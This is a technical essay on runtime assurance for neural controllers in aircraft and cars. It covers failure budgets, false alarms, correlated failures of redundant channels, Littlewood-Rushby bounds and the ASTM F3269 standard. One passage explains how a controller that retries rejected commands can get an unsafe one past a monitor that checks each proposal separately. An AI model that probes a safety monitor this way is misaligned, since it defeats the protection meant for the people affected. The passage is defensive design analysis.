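A designer can usually lower m by making the monitor act earlier, but this raises φ. In the first budget, halving m would prevent 5 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour, but each extra false alarm causes 10⁻⁴ accidents on average. The change therefore makes the system safer only if it adds fewer than one false alarm per 2,000 hours, an increase of just 5% over the existing rate.

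A slower fallback also forces the monitor to act earlier. Skoog and Hook (2019), in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance*, analyse a simple autopilot that controls only roll and must never bank the aircraft beyond 90 degrees, with the human pilot as the fallback. By their equations, if the aircraft is rolling outwards at 60 degrees per second, the monitor could wait until the bank reached 79 degrees before handing over to a pilot who reacted instantly and perfectly. The limit is 69 degrees for a pilot who needs half a second to react, and 60 degrees for one who does nothing. The lower limits cause more false alarms, but if the designer chose 79 degrees and the pilot needed half a second, f would rise instead.

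Frequent switching can also make the fallback less reliable. *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes tests in which researchers deliberately gave a small drone's autopilot unreliable position data. (Part 23 contains the US rules for small aeroplanes.) The monitor tripped several times in each flight and handed control to a human pilot. The handovers became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. Most of these alarms were responses to real faults in the data, but false alarms would presumably confuse a pilot in the same way. The researchers concluded that the pilot needs a prompt and aggressive alert.

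Better sensors can reduce misses and false alarms together, and there is a limit to what a monitor can do without them. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider two states that the monitor has to tell apart, where the same command is safe in one and unsafe in the other. They prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the permitted chance of approving an unsafe command in the second state, and β is the chance of refusing the safe command in the first. The number δ measures how different the monitor's information is in the two states, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). If δ is 0.9 and α may be at most 10⁻⁴, the monitor must refuse the command in about 10% of the cases where it is safe. A better algorithm cannot lower this rate, but the designer can avoid the problem by allowing only commands that are safe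 in both states, or by showing beforehand that the system never reaches the second state.

### A bound on unnecessary alarms

Littlewood and Rushby give a bound for the rate of false alarms, which they call Type 2 failures. It applies to a monitor so simple that it is possibly perfect, meaning that one can state a probability that it has no dangerous fault at all:

rate of unnecessary alarms ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂.

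P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes unnecessary alarms, and F₂ is how often it would raise them if it did. M₂ is the rate of unnecessary alarms from anything the monitor shares with the main controller, such as a sensor.

They consider a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³ sufficient for missed alarms, because the main controller rarely fails and the two numbers multiply. Unnecessary alarms can occur even when the main controller is working. So either P₂, the probability of imperfection for unnecessary alarms, must be much smaller, such as their example of 10⁻⁶, or the consequences of an unnecessary alarm must be modest. Testing can relax this requirement. If enough tests without an unnecessary alarm support an F₂ of about 10⁻³ per hour, a P₂ of 10⁻³ gives the same product as before, 10⁻⁶ per hour, plus M₂.

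For a neural controller, this bound is probably too optimistic as an estimate of φ, because it counts only alarms caused by faults in the monitor. A monitor with safety margins also interrupts the network needlessly when it is working as designed. The real one-tenth-scale racing car in the previous section ran mostly under its fallback, and nothing suggested that its monitor was faulty.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) deals with this second kind of false alarm. The method starts from a probabilistic model of the system, in which the monitor receives only some observations and not the true state. The risk of a sequence of observations is the probability that the system is in danger given those observations. The paper defines a monitor as correct if it raises an alarm for every sequence above one risk threshold and for none below another. In one example, the threshold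 is a risk of one in four, so a correct monitor can raise no alarm even when the chance of danger is substantial. The designer still has to choose thresholds that fit the failure budget.

### American Airlines Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami went out of control at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Safety Recommendation* (1998) describes how the aircraft rolled to extreme angles in both directions and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

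The computers that drew the main cockpit displays checked for unreliable data. If the roll angle seemed to change by more than 40 degrees per second, they reset and tested themselves for several seconds so that the pilots would not see false readings. In this upset the readings were correct, but the computers reset anyway. The captain said the displays went out for "2 to 3 seconds", which left the pilots with only the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". The NTSB recommended changing the software so that it would not reset the displays during a similar upset.

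The NTSB's report on the 1997 accident gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain enough airspeed while levelling off, followed by improper stall recovery. The alarm did not cause the loss of control, but losing the displays made a dangerous situation worse by an amount nobody can determine.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as designed, but an implausible roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data. The inequality of Wan and colleagues helps explain why. A faulty signal and a real, violent roll can both produce a reading above 40 degrees per second, so a check based only on this number can hardly distinguish them, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that the display system had enough information for a much better check. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there and suggest alternatives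 such as a fault-tolerant data connection or checksums, which detect corrupted data directly.

Flight 903 also shows why g can be much larger than it looks. g should be averaged over the situations in which false alarms occur, and these may be far from normal flight. Suppose one false alarm in 100 comes during an upset, and the fallback then fails one time in ten. These cases alone would raise g to 10⁻³, ten times the value in the worked budgets. In the first budget, the accident rate from false alarms would rise to 10⁻⁵ per hour.

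Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since the main computers had better data. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

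Some newer designs also let the two sides communicate. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Neural Simplex passes limited information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. The paper's own design extends such cooperation to perception, the software that interprets sensor data. This may well work, but the A340 case suggests that the failure budget should include any such link, along with the other things the two sides share.

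### Giving the network no credit

The backward calculation allows the network at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ demands per hour, and someone has to show that it stays within that limit. A certified probability p of completing a T-hour run without failure bounds the demand rate λ at about (1 − p)/T, provided that the plant model holds in service, every run begins in the certified starting set, and the proof counts every demand as a failure.

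One policy avoids this problem by giving the network no credit. The monitor and the fallback must then meet the whole target however badly the network behaves. The certified probability matters only for availability, the share of time the network can stay in control.

Slagel, White and colleagues take this approach in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems), using computer-checked proofs developed at NASA. They prove a general rule for switching between an unknown main controller and a trusted one, and apply it to drones that follow another drone, avoid an oncoming one or stay inside a circular airspace. The proofs treat the main controller as a black box but assume limits on how fast it can make the drone fly, so even under this policy, something other than the network has to guarantee those limits.

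The aviation standard F3269 is written for similar cases. ASTM says one of its benefits is that it allows the use of functions that may lack the evidence conventional certification requires. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and fallback must each have the assurance level that the network's function would otherwise need.

Wan and colleagues turn the no-credit policy into a theorem. Their monitor first computes the set of commands it would permit, without trusting anything the network reports, and the network's command reaches the actuators only if it is in that set. For a whole run, they prove that

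probability of a safety violation ≤ Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range the monitor considers possible. Σε sums the chance at each step that the monitor permits a command that is unsafe for at least one state in that range. η is the chance that the design-time proof, which includes the fallback, does not hold. This "risk ledger" is the closest recent work comes to a failure budget for runtime assurance. It does not include λ, and the bound stays the same even if engineers replace the network mid-run with one designed to cause an accident.

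If the monitor computes the permitted set deterministically, it can make every ε zero. The budget then has only two shares, one for estimating the state and one for the design-time proof. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ for a one-hour run and each gets half. With ten decisions a second and a single measurement whose errors follow a bell curve, the monitor must allow for errors of about seven standard deviations, compared with about two for a 95% interval. It is hard to know whether a real sensor's errors follow a bell curve that far out. Allowing for such large errors also shrinks the set of permitted commands, so the fallback takes over more often.

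Computing the permitted set first matters because a network may propose more than one command. Wan and colleagues describe a monitor that tests each proposal separately and wrongly approves 5% of unsafe ones. If all the proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor approves at least one is 40% within ten attempts and 92% within 50. This can happen even if the network isn't malicious, because many planners routinely retry after a rejection. So a value of m measured with one network may be far too low for another.

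The theorem is sound, but its claim that the network affects only performance relies heavily on η, which has to cover the fallback's risk under any network, including one that triggers the fallback constantly. This is reasonable for a fallback with a proof and redundant hardware. If the fallback is a pilot, every handover adds some risk, so a poor network makes the system less safe as well as less available.

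### Sharing the credit

The other policy counts evidence about the network and multiplies its demand rate by the probability that the protection fails, as in the backward calculation. Littlewood and Rushby make the formal case for it. They bound the rate of undetected failures by

M₁ + F₁ × P₁,

where F₁ is the failure rate of the main controller, P₁ the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure, and M₁ the rate of failures from shared parts. If the controller failed once in 10,000 hours and P₁ were 10⁻³, the product would be 10⁻⁷ per hour. The event tree's f comes on top, because their bound covers only detection.

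The same idea appears in aircraft development guidelines, which grade the rigour of development from Level E up to Level A. The guidelines suggest that a Level A system can consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. The main channel gets credit for its Level C development, although that would not be enough by itself. However, this guidance was written for conventional software, and it is not obvious what counts as Level C evidence for a neural network.

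Hook and colleagues take a middle position. They write that the controller "need not be a total black box" and that the case for certification is better with at least some evidence that it works in part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which the aircraft can fly. Nagarajan and colleagues read this as allowing "partial credit" for any assurance work already done on the controller, though Hook and colleagues give no number for it. They also assume that the monitor and the recovery system meet the highest assurance level the system requires, so evidence about the controller strengthens the overall argument but does not let the designer use a weaker monitor. Skoog and Hook repeat this in their later report for the FAA.

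The policies produce very different numbers. The table uses the second worked budget, with a target of 10⁻⁷ and the same false alarms. For the no-credit policy, the assumed demand rate is one per hour, which is still generous because a network making ten decisions a second could in principle cause trouble 36,000 times an hour. The last row applies the earlier 3/n rule for tests without a failure.

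| | Shared credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per hour | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Permitted m and f, each | 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Test demands without a failure needed for each | 30,000 | 67 million |

Engineers could plausibly run 30,000 realistic tests, but they could run 67 million only in simulation, so in practice the no-credit policy needs a proof. It also needs better hardware, because the fallback computer described earlier has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of being broken at any moment, which is about a thousand times its share of the failure budget. That computer would need redundant backups of its own.

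In return, a retrained network needs no new safety evidence under the no-credit policy, as long as it stays within the limits assumed in the proof. With shared credit, it needs new evidence for λ, and possibly for m, since it may fail in ways the old one did not.

Engineers could also combine these approaches by measuring how often the monitor misses demands and raises false alarms, then putting those figures into the event tree with a deliberately pessimistic λ rather than a certified value or the worst case. This seems the most practical choice for a neural controller, because even weak evidence that demands are rare greatly reduces how reliable the monitor and the fallback need to be. But any credit for the network relies on multiplying λ by m, which is valid only if m is the monitor's chance of missing the failures that this particular network produces.

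## When may the failure probabilities be multiplied?

Suppose a system has two channels, A and B, and either can keep it safe alone. The system then fails only when both channels fail on the same demand, which happens with probability

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Suppose channels A and B each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, the probability that B fails when A has failed is still 10⁻³, and the system fails once in a million demands. If both channels fail on exactly the same demands, that probability is 1, and the system fails once in 1,000 demands, so B adds no protection. Testing A and B separately would show the same failure rates in both cases.

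Much of the theory comes from work on nuclear reactors, where both channels wait for a demand, such as an overheating core, and either one can shut the reactor down. In runtime assurance, channel A is the neural controller and channel B is the monitor with its fallback. Tests with artificial faults measure how often the monitor misses those faults, but the accident rate depends on how often it misses the network's own failures.

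### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested engineers' hope that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their 241 outputs per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

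Most of the programs (23) succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reworks the data and estimates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, about 100 standard deviations above that estimate, including two on which eight programs failed.

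Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs far more often than these totals suggest. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one California program failed on all of them too. The California program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. For example, several students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Most of their programmers had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time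 programmer shared several faults with others.

AI-written programs also fail together more often than independence predicts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

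Redundancy still helped in both experiments. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, whose 10,469 failures account for 218 of the 387. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three in the older experiment were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. Some groups, however, were worse than some single programs, so an average benefit doesn't justify a reliability figure for one particular system.

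Separate development can also reduce safety. Boeing decided against diverse software versions for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations in which software and system engineers catch mistaken requirements.

### Easy and hard demands

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate development does not produce independent failures. Imagine picking a program at random from all those that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that this program fails on demand x, which makes θ(x) a measure of how difficult x is. If two teams work without any contact, both of their programs fail on a given x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the demands that occur in service, the probability that both fail is

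E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the failure probability of a single program, so the first term on the right is the usual product. The second term, the variance, is zero only if practically every demand is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is a sign that the demand is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

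P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB),

where pA and pB are the failure probabilities of the two channels. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

For example, suppose one demand in 100 is hard for channel A, which fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the easy ones. Its failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. The table pairs channel A with three possible versions of channel B, each of which also fails once in 1,000 demands.

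| Where B fails | B's failure probability on A's hard demands | B's failure probability on A's easy demands | Covariance | P(both fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same hard demands | 0.1 | 0 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Equally often on all demands | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Only on A's easy demands | 0 | 0.00101 | −10⁻⁶ | 0 |

When the same demands are hard for both channels, the channels fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, so the product of their failure probabilities is 10⁻⁶. A negative covariance can lower the joint probability by at most that amount, because probabilities cannot fall below zero. A positive covariance can raise it by almost 10⁻³, if both channels always fail on the same demands.

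Nobody can calculate the covariance for a new system, since that would require many programs written by each method. Engineers can instead test both channels together. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. By the same rule, 10⁻⁶ would require 4.6 million. The covariance may also change as engineers fix faults. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse.

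### Sizewell B and the possibly perfect channel

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. The original target for the primary system was one failure in 10,000 demands, but the UK inspectorate accepted one in 1,000 after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable.

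Engineers could plausibly claim that the secondary system's software had no faults, but they could not credibly claim this for the primary system. Littlewood and Rushby found that this difference allows engineers to multiply two probabilities without knowing the covariance.

They call a channel perfect if it will never fail on any demand, however long it operates. P(B imperfect) is the probability that there is at least one demand on which B would fail. The proof has five steps:

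1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. The right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B imperfect).
4. B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design and is the same for every demand. It gives no clue as to whether A will fail on this one. If pA is known, then P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) = pA.
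5. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ pA × P(B imperfect).

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The bound needs no covariance because step 2 already assumes the worst overlap, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The proof does not work if B is merely reliable. It would then have to use "B fails on this demand" instead of "B is imperfect", and step 4 would no longer be true, because B's failure suggests that the demand is hard. In the first row of the table, learning that B has failed raises the probability that A fails from 0.001 to 0.1.

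This approach makes the claim for B fragile, because a single test failure during B's final assessment proves that it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel. Experts must also judge P(B imperfect), because nobody can build B thousands of times and count the imperfect ones. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple channel with extensive formal verification, but admit that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities.

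### Monitors that work continuously

A neural controller operates all the time, so its failures have a rate per hour, F₁. If P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, the same reasoning gives a probability of F₁ × dt × P₁ that the controller fails during a short time dt and the monitor is imperfect. Dividing by dt and adding M₁ for shared parts gives the bound from the previous section:

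rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + F₁ × P₁.

This form suits networks that engineers retrain, because a perfect monitor catches the failures of any network. After retraining, engineers only have to re-estimate F₁, as long as the new network stays within any limits assumed in the monitor's proof.

M₁, however, is added to F₁ × P₁, so no other factor reduces it. In the earlier example, F₁ × P₁ was 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a shared sensor also misleads both the controller and the monitor once in a million hours, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a better monitor would hardly lower it. Such a weakness is easy to overlook in sensor processing. Littlewood and Rushby cite the October 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which was caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from the angle-of-attack data. That software had no diverse backup.

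### Doubts about both channels at once

The theorem assumes that the assessors know pA and P(B imperfect). In practice they only have beliefs about these probabilities, and evidence about one channel can change their beliefs about the other. If A fails a test because its developers misread a requirement, the assessors will wonder whether B's developers misread it too.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that something common to both channels is wrong, such as a safety requirement. In that case, they assume the worst, that A is certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

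P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB ≤ C + PA × PB,

where PA is the assessors' probability that A fails on a demand, and PB their probability that B is imperfect. With C = 10⁻⁵ and the other two at 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. More than 90% of it comes from C. Reducing PB to 10⁻⁴ would lower the total only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵.

The value of 10⁻⁵ comes from British practice. UK assessors often apply a claim limit, accepting no failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, whatever the calculated value. Guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures. However, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, cite a much lower claim of 10⁻⁹ per demand for the combined safety systems of the UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor.

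Littlewood and Rushby interpret the dominance of C in two ways. Perhaps people should be sceptical of claims of extremely high reliability. Or perhaps C is too crude, because it combines real common faults, for which they find 10⁻⁷ plausible, with the assessors' difficulty keeping their beliefs about the two channels separate.

They think monitors can avoid this problem. A monitor checks a simple safety property, while the controller follows detailed requirements, so assessors can judge the two separately. Only M₁ remains, and good design can make it small. This argument is less convincing if the network's certified probability, the monitor and the fallback all rely on the same plant model. An error in that model could make the network fail more often than expected and also make the monitor miss those failures. M₁ has to include that possibility, and for an airliner M₁ alone would have to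 be below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### Working with limited confidence

Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a bound that does not require the assessors' beliefs to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that P(B imperfect) is below 10⁻⁴. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however the doubts are related, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

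Zhao and colleagues address another difficulty, which is that tests can hardly distinguish a perfect program from one that fails extremely rarely. In the worst case, no number of successful tests increases confidence that the program is perfect. They therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is at most some tiny number ε. A reactor might face 100 demands in 50 years, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ would give it a 99% chance of never seeing a failure. If q is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, they prove that

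P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − q) + pA × q.

Like C, ε is added without being multiplied by pA, because even a quasi-perfect channel could fail on just those demands that defeat A.

Under this weaker condition, tests help, but slowly. In one example, ε is 10⁻⁶, pA is below 10⁻⁴, and B starts with at least a 22% chance of being perfect, a figure taken from Knight and Leveson's experiment, where six of the 27 programs never failed. The upper limit on q is still 0.74 after 100,000 tests without a failure, and it falls to 0.00014 after ten million. The system's bound is then about 10⁻⁶ at 85% confidence. But the same ten million tests would support a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for B alone at the same confidence, so the theorem adds nothing here.

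It helps much more if careful analysis has already shown that B is very likely to be perfect. If that probability starts at 90%, the bound on the system's failure probability after 100,000 tests is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 2 × 10⁻⁵ from the tests of B alone.

A failure budget, however, needs an average failure probability, not just a level of confidence. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that q is below 10⁻². The average failure probability could still be about 0.05, because these beliefs allow a 5% chance that both channels are useless. The result depends heavily on what the assessor can rule out completely. If the assessor is also certain that pA is no worse than 10⁻³ and q no worse than 10⁻¹, the average is at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁶.

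### Mobileye's approximate independence

Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving company, multiplies the failure probabilities of channels that are merely reliable. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving, a thousand times fewer than their figure for human drivers. They calculate that demonstrating this on the road would take about 10⁹ hours, or thirty billion miles, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. They propose to prove that the planning software follows formal rules of safe driving and to test the sensing on recorded data. They say that about 10⁵ hours of data would be enough if the sensing is redundant.

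The argument does not need full independence. It assumes that any two sensing subsystems fail together with a probability of at most c times the product of their failure probabilities. If three subsystems vote and each fails with a probability of at most p, there are three pairs that could cause a wrong majority, so

P(majority wrong) ≤ 3cp².

With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour, the bound is 3c × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target if c is no more than about 3. By the 3/n rule, showing that p is below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 failure-free hours rather than 100,000, but this is a minor correction.

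The value of c is a much bigger problem. Because c equals 1 + Cov(θA, θB)/(pA × pB), the argument still relies on the unknown covariance. In the first row of the earlier table, c is 100. For the pair of student programs that shared 323 failures, it is over 1,000. If two subsystems always failed together, c would be 1/p, or 100,000 here. To confirm from driving data that c is at most 3, engineers would have to show that each pair fails together at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. That would take about 10¹⁰ hours without a joint failure, which is ten times the driving the method was meant to avoid.

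The claimed saving in data is therefore real only if engineers have another good reason to believe that c is small. The physics of the sensors provides part of that reason. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) proposes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Mud on a lens affects the cameras, while metal plates on the road may interfere with the radar. But heavy snow could impair all three, and the paper assumes that the channels fail independently without measuring whether they do.

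Weast calculates that two channels that each fail once in 10⁴ hours would fail together once in 10⁸ hours, and that 100 cars could test each channel in a few months. Multiplying hourly rates also assumes a particular failure duration. If the channels are independent, 10⁸ hours is correct for failures that last half an hour. Failures that last one second would coincide about once in 2 × 10¹¹ hours, and failures that last ten hours, such as those caused by mud left uncleaned, about once in five million hours.

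### Can a learned or approximate monitor be possibly perfect?

A monitor with a learned part usually does not qualify as "possibly perfect". Suppose engineers train a second network to recognise situations that the controller handles badly, and it misses 1% of failures in tests. The monitor is certainly imperfect, so P₁ is 1 and the bound becomes M₁ + F₁, as if there were no monitor. It may still prevent most accidents, but engineers have to measure its miss rate on the controller's own failures. Even if it missed nothing in the tests, they would need a proof or a very large number of tests to make a strong claim.

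A learned barrier function could be perfect. If a verifier proved it correct everywhere, it would not matter that engineers had found it by training. Such proofs are often impractical, so Henzinger and colleagues' monitor checks only the states that the system could reach soon. In that design, the checking program could be possibly perfect even though the learned function is not.

Learned perception is harder to deal with. A monitor may apply an exact rule to the distance ahead, but if a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, the monitor as a whole is only reliable. If the controller uses the same estimate, errors in the estimate also belong in M₁.

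Even a monitor with no learned parts may check a property that only approximates the hazard. According to Littlewood and Rushby, perfection can refer only to the property that the monitor checks. They treat how well that property matches the real danger as a question of reliability, because the match varies from one demand to another. On the A340 that had two engines run short of fuel, the separate unit checked for low fuel in the tanks that feed the engines. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among all the tanks, which could have raised an alarm much earlier.

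An approximation that errs only on the safe side does not weaken the claim about missed failures. For example, a monitor whose model gives a car weaker brakes than it has will never intervene too late, though it will raise more unnecessary alarms. But this holds only within the limits of the plant model. If the model covers gusts of at most 15 m/s, a stronger gust can cause an accident without first violating the property.

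Let u be the probability that a controller failure does not violate the monitored property in time. A failure can go undetected because the monitor is faulty or because the property does not reveal it, so the bound becomes

M₁ + F₁ × (P₁ + u).

If the controller fails once in 10,000 hours, with P₁ = 10⁻³ and u = 10⁻², then the second term is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and almost all of it comes from u. A more thorough proof of the monitor's code would barely change this. Because u depends on how this network fails, engineers have to re-estimate it whenever they retrain the network.

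## What does ASTM F3269 require?

F3269, the aviation industry's standard for runtime assurance, avoids most of the difficulties of multiplying probabilities because it does not require an estimate of how often the neural controller fails. ASTM, which publishes it, is a private standards organisation, and experts from manufacturers, universities and aviation authorities helped to write the standard. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), contains 32 numbered requirements, none of which sets a failure rate for the network or for anything else.

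### The five parts

The neural controller is a "complex function", a term that covers any hardware or software that has not gone through the design checks aviation authorities accept. The other four parts must be "assured", which means there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously.

The *input manager* checks the data before the monitor and the fallback use it. It removes or marks impossible values. For example, a compass reading may arrive as a 32-bit number, but a heading must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. The input manager also checks whether independently measured quantities fit a known model of the aircraft's behavior. If the measured height falls by 100 m while the vertical speed reads zero, one of the two must be wrong. The input manager must also report the accuracy and delay of everything it passes on.

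These checks can turn data from an unassured sensor into assured data, but they detect impossible readings more easily than plausible errors. A heading that is wrong by 90 degrees still lies between 0 and 360, so only comparing it with other data would reveal the error. If a second neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images, the designer needs an independent measurement to check the estimate against.

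The *safety monitor* watches the network's commands, the commands that leave the switch, the aircraft's behaviour, or some combination of these. It must always select exactly one source of commands. A system may have several monitors, in which case an "arbitrator" inside the safety monitor resolves any conflict between their outputs.

Only the safety monitor controls the *RTA switch*, which must pass on commands from exactly one source. A barrier filter fits this rule awkwardly because it slightly alters the network's command. A designer would probably have to present the filter as a fallback that receives the network's command through the input manager.

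The *recovery function* is the fallback. It may use only assured data, must have a command ready when the monitor selects it, and must keep the aircraft within its limits. It should also signal the monitor when it cannot provide a command. ASTM lists this last point among the numbered requirements, but the word "should" makes it a recommendation. A designer who ignored it could build a monitor that switches to a fallback that has failed.

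### The trigger threshold and the four scenarios

The designer has to set two limits. The outer one, the "predefined bounds", marks where the aircraft stops being safe, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The inner one is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor hands control to the fallback. In the earlier example of the car travelling at 20 m/s, the obstacle sets the bound, and the threshold is 42.3 m before it, including the allowance for delays and sensor errors.

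Both limits may change during operation, as they must for an aircraft flying over hills. ASTM warns that limits recalculated in this way may be imprecise and may need an extra margin. The standard describes four scenarios, all of which start with the network in control:

| Scenario | What happens | Who has control at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The aircraft stays inside the threshold | Network | Safe |
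| b | It crosses the threshold and the fallback brings it back | Network | Safe |
| c | It crosses the threshold and stays within the bounds, but the network cannot resume | Fallback | Safe |
| d | It crosses the threshold and the fallback cannot keep it within the bounds | Fallback | Failure |

Scenario c counts as safe however long it lasts, even though an aircraft in flight eventually runs out of fuel.

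None of the four scenarios includes a missed demand, in which the aircraft crosses the threshold and the monitor does nothing. A missed demand is still a failure under the standard, because the aircraft eventually crosses the outer bounds. A designer who tested only these four scenarios would overlook the monitor's miss probability m. In the first worked budget, missed demands caused half of the accidents that began with a demand.

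### RTA System Coverage

Before using the system, the designer must work out where it can protect the aircraft. An operating point is a combination of conditions such as speed and height. For each fallback, the designer finds the set of operating points at which there is evidence that it can keep the aircraft safe, and for each monitor, the set at which it can detect misbehaviour. RTA System Coverage is

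D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

where the first bracket combines the sets of all the fallbacks and the second combines the sets of all the monitors. A point belongs to the result if at least one fallback and at least one monitor work there. The designer must ensure that nobody uses the system anywhere else.

Suppose a drone should be able to fly at any speed from 0 to 30 m/s, and has these parts:

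| Part | Speeds at which it works |
|---|---|
| Fallback 1 stops and hovers within 3 seconds | 0–12 m/s |
| Fallback 2 turns into a holding circle within 5 seconds | 15–30 m/s |
| Monitor 1 warns 6 seconds ahead | 0–20 m/s |
| Monitor 2 warns 3 seconds ahead | 0–25 m/s |

The fallbacks together cover 0–12 and 15–30 m/s, and the monitors cover 0–25 m/s. The drone's RTA System Coverage is therefore 0–12 and 15–25 m/s. It excludes speeds between 12 and 15 m/s, which no fallback covers, and speeds above 25 m/s, which no monitor covers.

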